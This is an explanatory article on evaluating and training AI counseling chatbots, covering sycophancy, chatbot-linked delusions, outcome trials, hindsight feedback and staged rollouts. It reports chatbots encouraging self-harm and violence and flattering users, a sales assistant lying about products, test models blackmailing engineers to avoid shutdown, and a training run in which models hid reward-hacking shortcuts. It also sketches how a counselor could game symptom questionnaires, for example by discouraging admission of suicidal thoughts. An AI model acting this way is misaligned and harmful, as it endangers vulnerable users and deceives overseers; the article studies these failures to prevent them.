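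On a 100-point scale, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the warmer versions clearly more helpful. Yet those who used a warmer version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship afterward. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, while the very warm one put people off.

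After a month, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and well-being. The confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm was probably small. Warmth made no clear difference to loneliness or social connection either. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a scale like the OQ-45. But they did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations probably didn't harm them. Many participants may not have been distressed at the start, and the chatbot was not designed to treat anyone.

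Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence, which they defined as growing sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants, but that figure shouldn't be treated as a rate of addiction. About 68 percent grew sadder at parting and 41 percent liked the chatbot less, so 28 percent would have shown both if the two trends were unrelated. Everyone was also about to lose access to the chatbot in the final week, which seems to have caused much of the sadness.

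The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11. It would take much longer than a month to find out whether this leads to real dependence.

It is unclear from these experiments whether companies could fix the problem by collecting ratings later. OpenAI has said it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues found that much of a warm chatbot's appeal wore off, which suggests that this change would reduce its advantage. But participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the weeks, so later ratings might favor it even more.

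Surveys can cover longer periods, but they are harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues cite some that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression. People may have those conversations because they are already distressed.

### Users who became delusional

The average effects in these experiments are small, but they could hide serious harm to a few people. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who said they had been harmed, or whose families said so, and whose conversations showed signs of delusions. Many of them came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages, and in a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

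All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways of traveling faster than light. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The chatbot may have drawn people in, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

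The study puts the overall rate of sycophancy at more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 percent in another. This figure is less informative because it includes messages that summarize what the user has just said, which made up 36 percent of the total. Counselors are trained to summarize in this way, but it becomes a problem when the summary presents a passing thought as a discovery.

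The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66 percent of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent, but in 10 percent it encouraged or assisted self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence only 17 percent of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17 and 33 percent, for how often it encouraged violence.

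One chatbot user came to believe that OpenAI was killing conscious AI systems and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The case shows that a chatbot can keep talking to someone in extreme danger, but not whether the person would have lived without it or how many others are at risk.

The rest of the study has the same limitation. The researchers selected people because they had been harmed, and did not compare them with people who had similar beliefs but didn't use chatbots. They also cite a search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have damaged, but the search included only cases that came to a psychiatrist's attention, so it doesn't show how common such harm is among users. AI companies have far more relevant data, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymized reports of harm with researchers and health authorities.

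### How newer models respond

Most of these conversations involved GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would do better in the same situations. They took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, from the conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the excerpts, each cut off after one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behavior.

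| Share of replies with the behavior | Original conversations | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62% | 36% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Romantic or other bonding behavior | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Assisting or encouraging harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original chatbots had behaved badly in them, so even the same model would tend to look better on a second try. The original chatbots may also have had saved notes about the user, which the test left out. GPT-5.4 still did much better than GPT-4o. It discouraged violence or self-harm in 63 percent of the replies the researchers checked for this, compared with 25 percent in the original conversations.

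There has been less progress on sycophancy itself. GPT-5.4 only returned to about the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o. The other models showed bonding behavior in between 10 percent of replies, for the small Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B, and 38 percent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27 percent, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having a model reason for longer before replying made little difference. Models released since then may score differently.

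Longer conversations made several problems worse. Adding 350 earlier messages to the excerpts raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41 percent. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and bonding behavior by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. A company that tests its chatbot only on short conversations will therefore underestimate the danger to people who talk to it for hours.

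Low sycophancy doesn't make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in the study, but only 5 percent of its relevant replies discouraged harm.

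## Training AI counselors on clients' later outcomes

A company could reward its chatbot when users recover instead of when they approve of a reply. The chatbot would then not be rewarded for flattery unless it helped users recover. But recovery takes weeks, and many people stop using an app before anyone can measure whether they got better. The company would also have to work out which of the chatbot's replies made a difference.

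### Choosing what to measure

A symptom questionnaire is the obvious signal, but it isn't the only one. This is a rough comparison of five candidates:

| Signal | Delay | Cost | Missing data | How a chatbot could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questionnaire | Weeks | Very low | Common once people stop using the app | Cheer users up just before they answer |
| Rating after users see the consequences | Days to months | Low | Common | Persuade users that a bad decision was right |
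| Daily functioning, such as sleep or missed work | Days to weeks | Low | Less common if a device records it | Affect how users remember their week, unless a device records it |
| Report from a partner or relative | Weeks | Moderate | Many users have nobody they want to ask | Difficult, unless the relative relies on the user's account |
| Clinician's assessment | Weeks to months | High | People skip appointments | Difficult, though clinicians rely heavily on what clients tell them |

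The more trustworthy signals tend to be slower or more expensive to collect, so it makes sense to combine them with quicker, cheaper ones. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Trier clinic planned to do this. Patients fill in an 11-item checklist at every session, a 30-item version of the OQ-45 every fifth session, and a 53-item inventory only at the beginning and end of treatment. Using the short checklist loses little information, since its scores correlate at 0.91 with an overall severity score from a much longer questionnaire. Before treatment, each patient also has a diagnostic interview with a trainee who won't be treating them.

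A company could similarly send every user a short questionnaire and pay clinicians to interview a few hundred of them, chosen at random. If a new version of the chatbot improved the questionnaire scores but not the clinicians' assessments, the company would have reason to distrust the scores.

Questions about daily functioning are useful because many of them are about things people can count. A pleasant conversation is less likely to change how many days of work someone says they missed than how they answer "How often have you felt down?" Relatives can also notice problems that the user can't. For example, someone who is becoming delusional may feel wonderful and give the chatbot the highest rating while their family is alarmed.

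### Trials that have measured outcomes

Researchers have already collected outcomes from thousands of people who used AI counselors. The first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College developed. The team assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that symptoms in the Therabot group fell by about 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating disorders.

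Those percentages include any improvement that would have happened anyway, and people on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, which can affect how they rate themselves. Clinicians also monitored the conversations. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no such system was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

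Trials from 2026 were larger and longer. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the Kai platform on distressed Israeli university students. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI counselor with a mood diary and guided exercises, by giving Mexican women free access. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial with pregnant women and new mothers from ethnic minorities in the United States.

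| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Symptoms fell by 19 to 51% in the Therabot group |
| Kai | 995 | Group therapy or waiting list | 12 weeks, plus a 3-month follow-up | Anxiety about 2.2 points lower than in either comparison group at 12 weeks |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 | No app until the trial ended | 6 months | Mental health better by 0.29 standard deviations |
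| Maternal health chatbot | 400 | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No difference in anxiety or depression |

Kai outperformed group therapy, but group therapy did little for anxiety in this trial. Students who received it ended up about as anxious as those on the waiting list. Kai also has a human support team on call around the clock, according to a university release on EurekAlert!, so the trial didn't test software working alone.

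The Mindsurf trial is the most informative for deciding what to reward. In the first week, 82 percent of the women with access used the app, but by six months fewer than 10 percent did. The benefits lasted anyway, and women with access also slept better and missed less work. Three months into the trial, Angelucci and colleagues randomly chose some of the women to keep their access for another three months. This raised use by 39 percent but brought no additional benefit, so a company that rewarded return visits would have encouraged extra use that didn't help these women.

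The maternal trial found no benefit on either questionnaire, though it could have detected one of about one point. However, the trial may not have been much of a test of AI counseling, because the chatbot appears to have been Rosie, which FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers* describes as an educational tool that answers health questions.

Reviews of trials generally find a small to moderate benefit for depression, but their results for anxiety vary more. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports an analysis of 20 trials in which generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, though a stricter statistical method made that result uncertain. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and could have been due to chance. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. SmarterArticles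 describes an analysis of 39 trials that found effects of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, but 35 of those trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 for depression and almost none for anxiety.

A chatbot's measured benefit depends heavily on the comparison group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reviewed studies of university students and found that chatbots beat weak comparisons, such as waiting lists, by about 0.4. Two studies that compared a chatbot with another conversational program found no reliable advantage.

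It is also unclear whether an AI counselor has to be built specifically for counseling. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, with no significant difference between them. But in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a counseling chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days.

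These trials show that companies could measure outcomes. They also suggest that learning from those outcomes would be hard, because if a chatbot beats no treatment by only 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, the difference between one version and the next will usually be much smaller.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A company could keep using ratings but ask for them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback. They argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own prediction of how well it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort this prediction. Training a chatbot on immediate ratings can therefore reward it for making users too optimistic.

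Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. In their main experiment, a small language model acted as a shopping assistant. It could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and then learned whether the product met the customer's requirement. After that, it judged which of two assistants had given better service. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on these judgments and another on judgments made before the customer learned the result.

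As training on immediate feedback went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. Eventually they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the televisions had it. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the truth.

Liang and colleagues then tried both versions on 200 people:

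| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase served the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have judged the two assistants equally good, even though one was misleading its customers.

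The method is harder to apply to counseling. The simulation can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but if a user asks whether to confront her sister about an unpaid loan, it would have to predict how the sister will react and how both of them will feel months later. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a simulation that doesn't receive its replies. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that confrontations usually end well, the chatbot will learn to recommend them.

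The company could instead ask the real user a month later. That is better than asking at the end of the conversation, but people's views of their own decisions can also be influenced. A user who cut off her sister on the chatbot's advice may have spent the month hearing from it that she was right.

Hindsight training also made little difference to sycophancy in general. On a separate test, the shopping assistant's sycophancy score was 68.5 percent before training, 70.0 percent after training on immediate feedback and 66.7 percent after training with hindsight.

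### Working out which replies helped

Suppose a user's depression score falls by 5 points in six weeks. A company training its AI counselor on this outcome must decide which replies to reward. AI researchers call this problem credit assignment. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 305 users of Ash, a therapy app from the American company Slingshot AI. The average user's sessions contained 633 messages. If half came from Ash, the company would have to choose among more than 300 replies.

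The simplest solution is to reward every reply that went to someone who improved. With enough users, helpful replies should be more common among those who improved, but so will replies that were merely responses to signs of improvement. For example, someone who is getting better tells the chatbot about good days, and the chatbot congratulates them. A company that trained on these records could teach the chatbot to congratulate users regardless of how they are doing.

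Assigning replies at random avoids this mistake, because people who were going to recover anyway should be equally common in both groups. But a single reply rarely has much effect. If a chatbot improves outcomes by a d of 0.3 and 300 replies contribute equally, each adds 0.001. By the formula for a therapist comparing two methods, a company would need about 15.7 million users per alternative to detect an effect that small.

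Randomizing whole versions of the chatbot is much more practical. If one version always asks users what they have already tried before it gives advice, the small effects of hundreds of these questions can add up. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions takes about 1,570 users per version, which a popular app could recruit in a day. Comparing each user's result with the expected course for similar people would reduce the number needed.

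The disadvantage is that the company learns which version is better but not why. It can find out which rules help by randomizing several of them separately. One coin toss could decide whether a user's chatbot asks before advising, another whether it sets homework, and another whether it challenges avoidance. Every user then counts toward all three comparisons, so the sample needed to test one rule, about 3,140 users, is enough to test all three. This works as long as each rule's effect doesn't depend much on the others.

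Individual replies are still worth randomizing if the company measures something that happens soon afterward. For example, it could vary how the chatbot suggests a walk and check whether the user takes one that day. A good suggestion might noticeably increase walking that day, even if its effect on depression six weeks later is undetectable. But walking is again a proxy, so the company would have to check separately whether more walking leads to less depression.

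### Shifting users toward what works

An ordinary trial assigns people to each option in fixed proportions until it ends. In an adaptive trial, researchers change the design as results come in, following rules they set in advance. A bandit algorithm does this continuously, giving more people the option that is doing best while still trying the others. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits," because a gambler facing several of them has to decide how long to keep testing each one.

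Suppose an app has two exercises for worry, and it asks users about their mood the next day. So far 12 of 20 users felt better after the first exercise and 8 of 20 after the second. There is about a 90 percent chance that the first is better, so a common type of bandit algorithm would give it to about 90 percent of the next users. If the proportions were the same after 200 users had tried each exercise, almost everyone would get the first. Fewer people get the worse exercise than in an ordinary trial, but the company also learns less about that exercise.

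John Piette and colleagues tested a related learning algorithm in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (2022). All 278 patients had chronic back pain, were in the health system for American military veterans, and received ten weeks of CBT for pain. One group had a 45-minute phone call with a therapist each week. The other group answered short automated calls every day, and the algorithm used their answers to recommend whether each patient should next get a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist.

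After three months, the two groups scored about the same on a questionnaire about how much back pain limited their daily activities. After six months, 37 percent of the algorithm's group had improved meaningfully, compared with 19 percent of the other group. The algorithm's group also needed less than half as much therapist time.

Piette and colleagues' algorithm learned from quick daily answers, while the researchers judged it on a separate questionnaire months later. An AI counselor could be trained and evaluated the same way, but choosing what to say in a conversation is far harder than choosing among the algorithm's three options.

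Bandit algorithms are less useful when results take a long time to arrive. If 1,000 people start using an app every day and the outcome takes six weeks, 42,000 people will have started before the first result comes in. The company then has to run an ordinary trial or use a faster signal, such as the next day's mood. With a faster signal, the algorithm may choose an exercise that distracts people for an evening over one that is unpleasant at first but helps for longer.

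### When unimproved users disappear from the results

Suppose 1,000 people start using an AI counselor. Three hundred fill in the final questionnaire, and their scores improve by 5 points on average. The company then updates the chatbot. Of the next 1,000 people, 200 fill in the questionnaire, and their scores improve by 6 points on average. The company can truthfully report that the average improvement among people who completed the questionnaire rose from 5 points to 6.

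If the people who dropped out didn't change, the update made things worse:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| People who started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who finished | 300 | 200 |
| Average improvement among those who finished | 5 points | 6 points |
| Average improvement among everyone who started | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |

The dropouts may have improved. If they improved by x points on average with either version, the overall averages are 1.5 + 0.7x before the update and 1.2 + 0.8x after it. The update is better only if x is more than 3, and the company can't determine that from data on the people who finished.

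Dropout on this scale is realistic. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that digital programs without human guidance can lose up to 96 percent of their users. The 305 people in Hull and colleagues' Ash study had all completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the study left out anyone who tried Ash and quit immediately. Hull and colleagues had six-week depression scores for 218 people, and five of them (2.3 percent) had gotten worse. If ten of the missing 87 had also gotten worse, the rate would have been 4.9 percent.

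The missing data become more dangerous if the company trains the chatbot on the outcomes it does have. A reward based only on people who finish goes up whenever someone who isn't improving leaves. The chatbot could therefore raise its reward by driving away the users who most need help, for instance by giving homework to people who are too depressed to do it.

Counting every dropout as unchanged removes that incentive, but it also gives the chatbot no credit for someone who recovers and leaves, so it rewards the chatbot for keeping people using it until the questionnaire arrives. Yet the women in the Mindsurf trial kept their gains after most had stopped using the app.

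The best solution is to find out what happened to the people who left. Angelucci and colleagues suggest collecting outcomes by text message, which is quick and cheap. The company wouldn't have to reach everyone. If it got answers from 100 of the 700 dropouts, chosen at random, and their improvements had a standard deviation of 6 points, it would know the dropouts' average improvement to within about 1.2 points. Some people wouldn't reply, so the company might have to call them or pay them to respond.

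### How a chatbot could learn to change the answers

Conversations with a chatbot can influence users' answers even when the questionnaires are complete. Suppose the reward is the fall in a user's depression score. Some conversations will happen to put people in a good mood just before they answer, and those people will report fewer symptoms. Training then makes such conversations more common, even if nobody intends this and the chatbot doesn't understand what a questionnaire is.

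A chatbot could also change how people interpret the questions. If it keeps telling a user that exhaustion is normal for someone with a demanding job, the user may stop counting it as a symptom. It could encourage people to dwell on their troubles at the start, which would make their later improvement look larger. Or it could become so friendly that users say they feel better than they do to avoid disappointing it. Most dangerously, it could learn to discourage people from admitting to suicidal thoughts, which count toward the PHQ-9 score. This would lower their scores while making them less likely to get help.

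The risk is greater when the same app provides the counseling and the questionnaire. Hull and colleagues presented Ash's questionnaires as an integral part of the experience, to help users reflect and track their progress. This may help users, but it also gives the conversation more chance to affect their answers. SmarterArticles raises a similar objection to trials that rely on people's reports of how they feel after talking to software designed to make them feel better.

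A company can reduce the risk by sending the questionnaire separately, at a time the chatbot can't predict. It can also keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. In trials of feedback to therapists, the benefit was smaller on separate questionnaires than on the ones therapists had seen. A similar gap after training an AI counselor would suggest that it had partly learned to improve clients' answers rather than their mental health. But if the company keeps choosing whichever version scores best on the measure it kept out of training, that measure gradually becomes a target too.

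### Whether any company trains on outcomes

No company appears to have shown publicly that it trains an AI counselor on changes in users' symptoms. Slingshot AI's Ash may come closest. In its 2025 launch announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, the company claims that Ash improves from "both immediate and longer-term signals." Radical Ventures, which invested in Slingshot, claims that Ash improves based on what helps users achieve their goals.

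Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology* gives more detail, though Nebius supplied the computers for the training, so it isn't an independent source either. It says the reward gives most weight to a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. The rest comes from another AI model's judgments and from users' ratings, return visits and choice of words. It doesn't list symptom scores as part of the reward. The experts may well favor replies that help people in the long run, but their choices are still predictions of how clients will do later.

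Slingshot AI has some of the data it would need, because users in the Ash study filled in depression and anxiety questionnaires for up to ten weeks. Nebius says that 76 percent of users reported less depression, a figure that seems to count any decrease. Hull and colleagues, some of whom work at Slingshot AI, classified 48 percent of the same users as non-responders. The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it started with a high score for depression or anxiety, so many would probably have improved without Ash.

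Other developers have less outcome data. Anand argues in *Resilience Outcomes Benchmark* that AI for mental health lacks training data labeled with what happened to people afterward, and proposes a public dataset covering recovery from events such as bereavement, divorce and job loss. Its first phase would consist of more than 10,000 short case descriptions labeled by experts, so it too would begin with predictions rather than actual outcomes.

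### Privacy and consent

To learn from outcomes, a company has to connect what someone said in March with how they felt in May. It has to keep a record of the conversation, or at least of which version the person used, and a way to contact them. Rosie does not collect personal information, according to FindATrial. That protects mothers who ask embarrassing questions, but it would also prevent the developers from linking answers to later health unless users separately agreed to join a study.

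Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy, because a user who describes a divorce, a rare illness and a dispute at a small company may be easy to identify from the conversation alone. Comparing whole versions of a chatbot protects privacy better than rewarding individual replies, because the company needs only the version and the scores and doesn't have to read or keep the conversation.

Many people refuse to share their data. Ash's developers asked users to opt in to the use of de-identified data. Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 records and excluded 563 as possibly fraudulent. More than a quarter of the remaining 1,245 people declined to take part.

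Refusals can also skew what a chatbot learns. People may be more likely to refuse if they are worried about an employer, an abusive partner or their immigration status, and advice that works for others may be wrong for them. A company could make it easier to agree by asking for permission to use questionnaire scores separately from permission to use conversations, since someone who won't share a conversation about their marriage might still report how they slept.

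Asking a partner or relative how the user is doing requires more care, because the request itself reveals that the user has sought help. The user would have to choose whom the company could contact, and that person would have to agree too. Consent to storing outcome scores also doesn't necessarily cover other uses, such as experiments that randomly decide whether the counselor challenges or comforts the user.

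## Testing changes before release and watching clients afterwards

Even a company that trains its AI counselor on users' recovery will sometimes make it worse. Because recovery takes weeks to measure, thousands of people could use the worse version before anyone noticed. The company can catch some bad updates before release by testing them on invented clients. It can catch others by releasing every update gradually, watching individual users and letting outsiders check its work.

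### Practice cases

A practice case is a simulated client, usually played by a language model that follows instructions about the client's problem and behavior. One client might be a woman who complains of sleeping badly. She has been thinking about suicide but will admit it only if asked directly. A chatbot that talks only about bedtime routines fails the case, even if its replies are kind. In another case, a man might keep asking the chatbot to agree that his sister is to blame for their quarrel. A longer case could test whether the chatbot changes its approach when a client returns each week slightly more depressed.

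The simulated client has to be able to respond, because a new version of the AI may reply differently and so change what the user says next. For this reason, a company can't test a conversation by replaying old transcripts, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market. Innolitics notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has suggested testing with "virtual patient avatars."

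A chatbot's replies vary, so the company has to run each test case many times. If the chatbot passes all n runs, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 passes in a row, it could still fail 1 percent of the time, or 100 times among 10,000 clients in the same situation. Simulations cost little, so the company could run the case 3,000 times. If the chatbot passed every time, the limit would fall to 0.1 percent, but only for clients who behave like the simulated one.

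Practice cases work best for faults that someone has anticipated. They can miss problems that appear only with real people, who ramble, joke, disappear for a week and mention important things in passing. In one test of a chatbot for depression, ten psychotherapists scored 48 sessions with artificial users and found that it carried out the treatment reliably. The test did not show whether depressed people would benefit.

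### Scoring whole sessions

Clinicians can also score an AI counselor's sessions with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which they use for human therapists. Its 11 items cover skills such as showing understanding and choosing suitable techniques. The maximum is 66 points, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence in CBT.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Arthur Herbener and colleagues that used this scale. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot. A second model monitored the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move from building a connection to analyzing the problem, trying a technique and wrapping up. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts.

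The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies. Its scores did not differ significantly from those in the six best of these studies, but it reached 40 in only 30 of its 65 sessions. It did better than the practitioners at showing empathy and validating feelings, and worse at identifying key beliefs, guiding students to their own insights and adapting techniques to the person. You would expect this pattern from a system that learned mostly from people's immediate reactions, although the study didn't test the cause.

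Two other studies compared AI and human therapists directly. In one, reported by Psychiatric News (2025), a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each treated the same role-played patient by text. The other comes from the company Limbic. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned volunteers to a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or one with an added "cognitive layer" that checks each message and each draft reply.

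| Study | Clients | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric News | One role-played patient | 75 mental health professionals who didn't know AI was involved | 43% rated the psychiatrist very skillful and 16% rated ChatGPT-3.5 so |
| Dolan | 65 students | Graduate students who knew it was an AI | Chatbot 38.1 points, earlier human average 40.3 |
| Rollwage and colleagues | 227 volunteers with low mood, worry or similar concerns | 22 clinicians who didn't know who had led each session | 4.5 with the added layer and 3.2 without it; human therapists scored below 4.5 |

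If Limbic's figures are averages per item, they correspond to about 50 and 35 points out of 66. By those scores, the layer seems to have turned a below-standard therapist into an excellent one. But the researchers include Limbic's chief executive, and each volunteer had only one session. Competence ratings have also had a mixed record of predicting how much human therapists' patients improved. Herbener told Dolan that judging chatbots may require new scales that account for sycophancy, because therapists often need to challenge what clients believe.

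### How well AI judges agree with clinicians

No company can pay clinicians to read every conversation. Rollwage and colleagues also collected 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users and had a language model score them. According to Innolitics, they checked the model against the clinicians' scores from the trial, and clinicians independently scored another 128 transcripts. Innolitics gives no figure for how closely the model and the clinicians agreed. In Moore and colleagues' study of delusional users, an AI model's labels matched the majority label from human raters 78 percent of the time.

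Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes because, as with users' ratings, more data reduces random errors but not bias, such as giving too much credit for warmth. A company therefore needs clinicians to score a random sample from each new version, not just approve the judge once.

It is even harder for an AI judge to recognize replies that lead to recovery. One model in Limbic's system tries to predict whether a reply will improve symptoms by more or less than average. Innolitics reports an F1 score of 0.61, where

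F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. If half of all replies are above average, a model that labeled every reply "above average" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Researchers calculate F1 in several ways, and 0.61 would be slightly better than guessing under some of them. Either way, a score of 0.61 is weak evidence that software can predict from a reply whether the client will get better.

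### Training against known faults

When a test reveals a fault, a company can train against it directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try this on ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The agents proposed training methods and examples, measured the results on public tests and tried again.

The researchers measured how far training moved a model from its original score toward a perfect one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of that gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model had originally deceived people in 40 percent of test cases, the agents would have reduced that to 6 percent and the human researchers to 32 percent. The agents' best methods also worked on tests they had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations with a difficult user,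 and on models more than four times as large.

That is encouraging, because training against a test can easily teach a model to pass only that test. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard safety examples improved sycophancy scores but did little to stop harmful replies in therapy conversations. Chen and colleagues' methods may do better, but the researchers evaluated them with general tests, not counseling conversations. A company trying these methods on an AI counselor could train it on some practice cases and test it on others, including some with a different kind of client.

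Explaining the reasons for good behavior may help a model apply a lesson to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from misbehaving in a test that used fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on cases resembling the test improved their scores on it, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although those situations were very different from the test. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why also helped.

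For an AI counselor, this might mean training on discussions of why a good therapist sometimes questions a client's plan, instead of on hundreds of examples of therapists disagreeing with clients. A model trained only on the examples might argue with someone who needed reassurance. Kutasov and colleagues did not study counseling, so this is only a promising idea.

Training against a fault can also hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The model's talk about shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as showing that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts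 the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs are a fair measure of actual shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run, not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably did cause the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. An AI counselor could have a similar problem if its company penalized phrases such as "you're absolutely right." The counselor might stop using them but still agree with clients by leaving out every reason for doubt.

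### Releasing an update to some users first

An update that passes these tests can still harm real users, so the company should first give it to a randomly chosen group while others keep the old version. Both groups need to start at the same time. Otherwise the company might compare people who joined in January with people who joined in June, who may already have been in better spirits.

Suppose 5 percent of users get reliably worse with the old version, and 7 percent would with the update. The number of final scores the company needs for each version is

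n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of deterioration, and the answer is about 2,200 people per version. If only 30 percent of users fill in the final questionnaire, the company has to start with about 7,400 people per version, and it still can't be sure whether those who left got worse.

The company should decide in advance what result will stop the release, and it should account for checking the results more than once. If the two versions are equally good, a single check has a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference, but ten checks have about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. That error rate may be acceptable for pausing an update, since a false alarm only causes a delay, but it is too high for announcing that the update works better.

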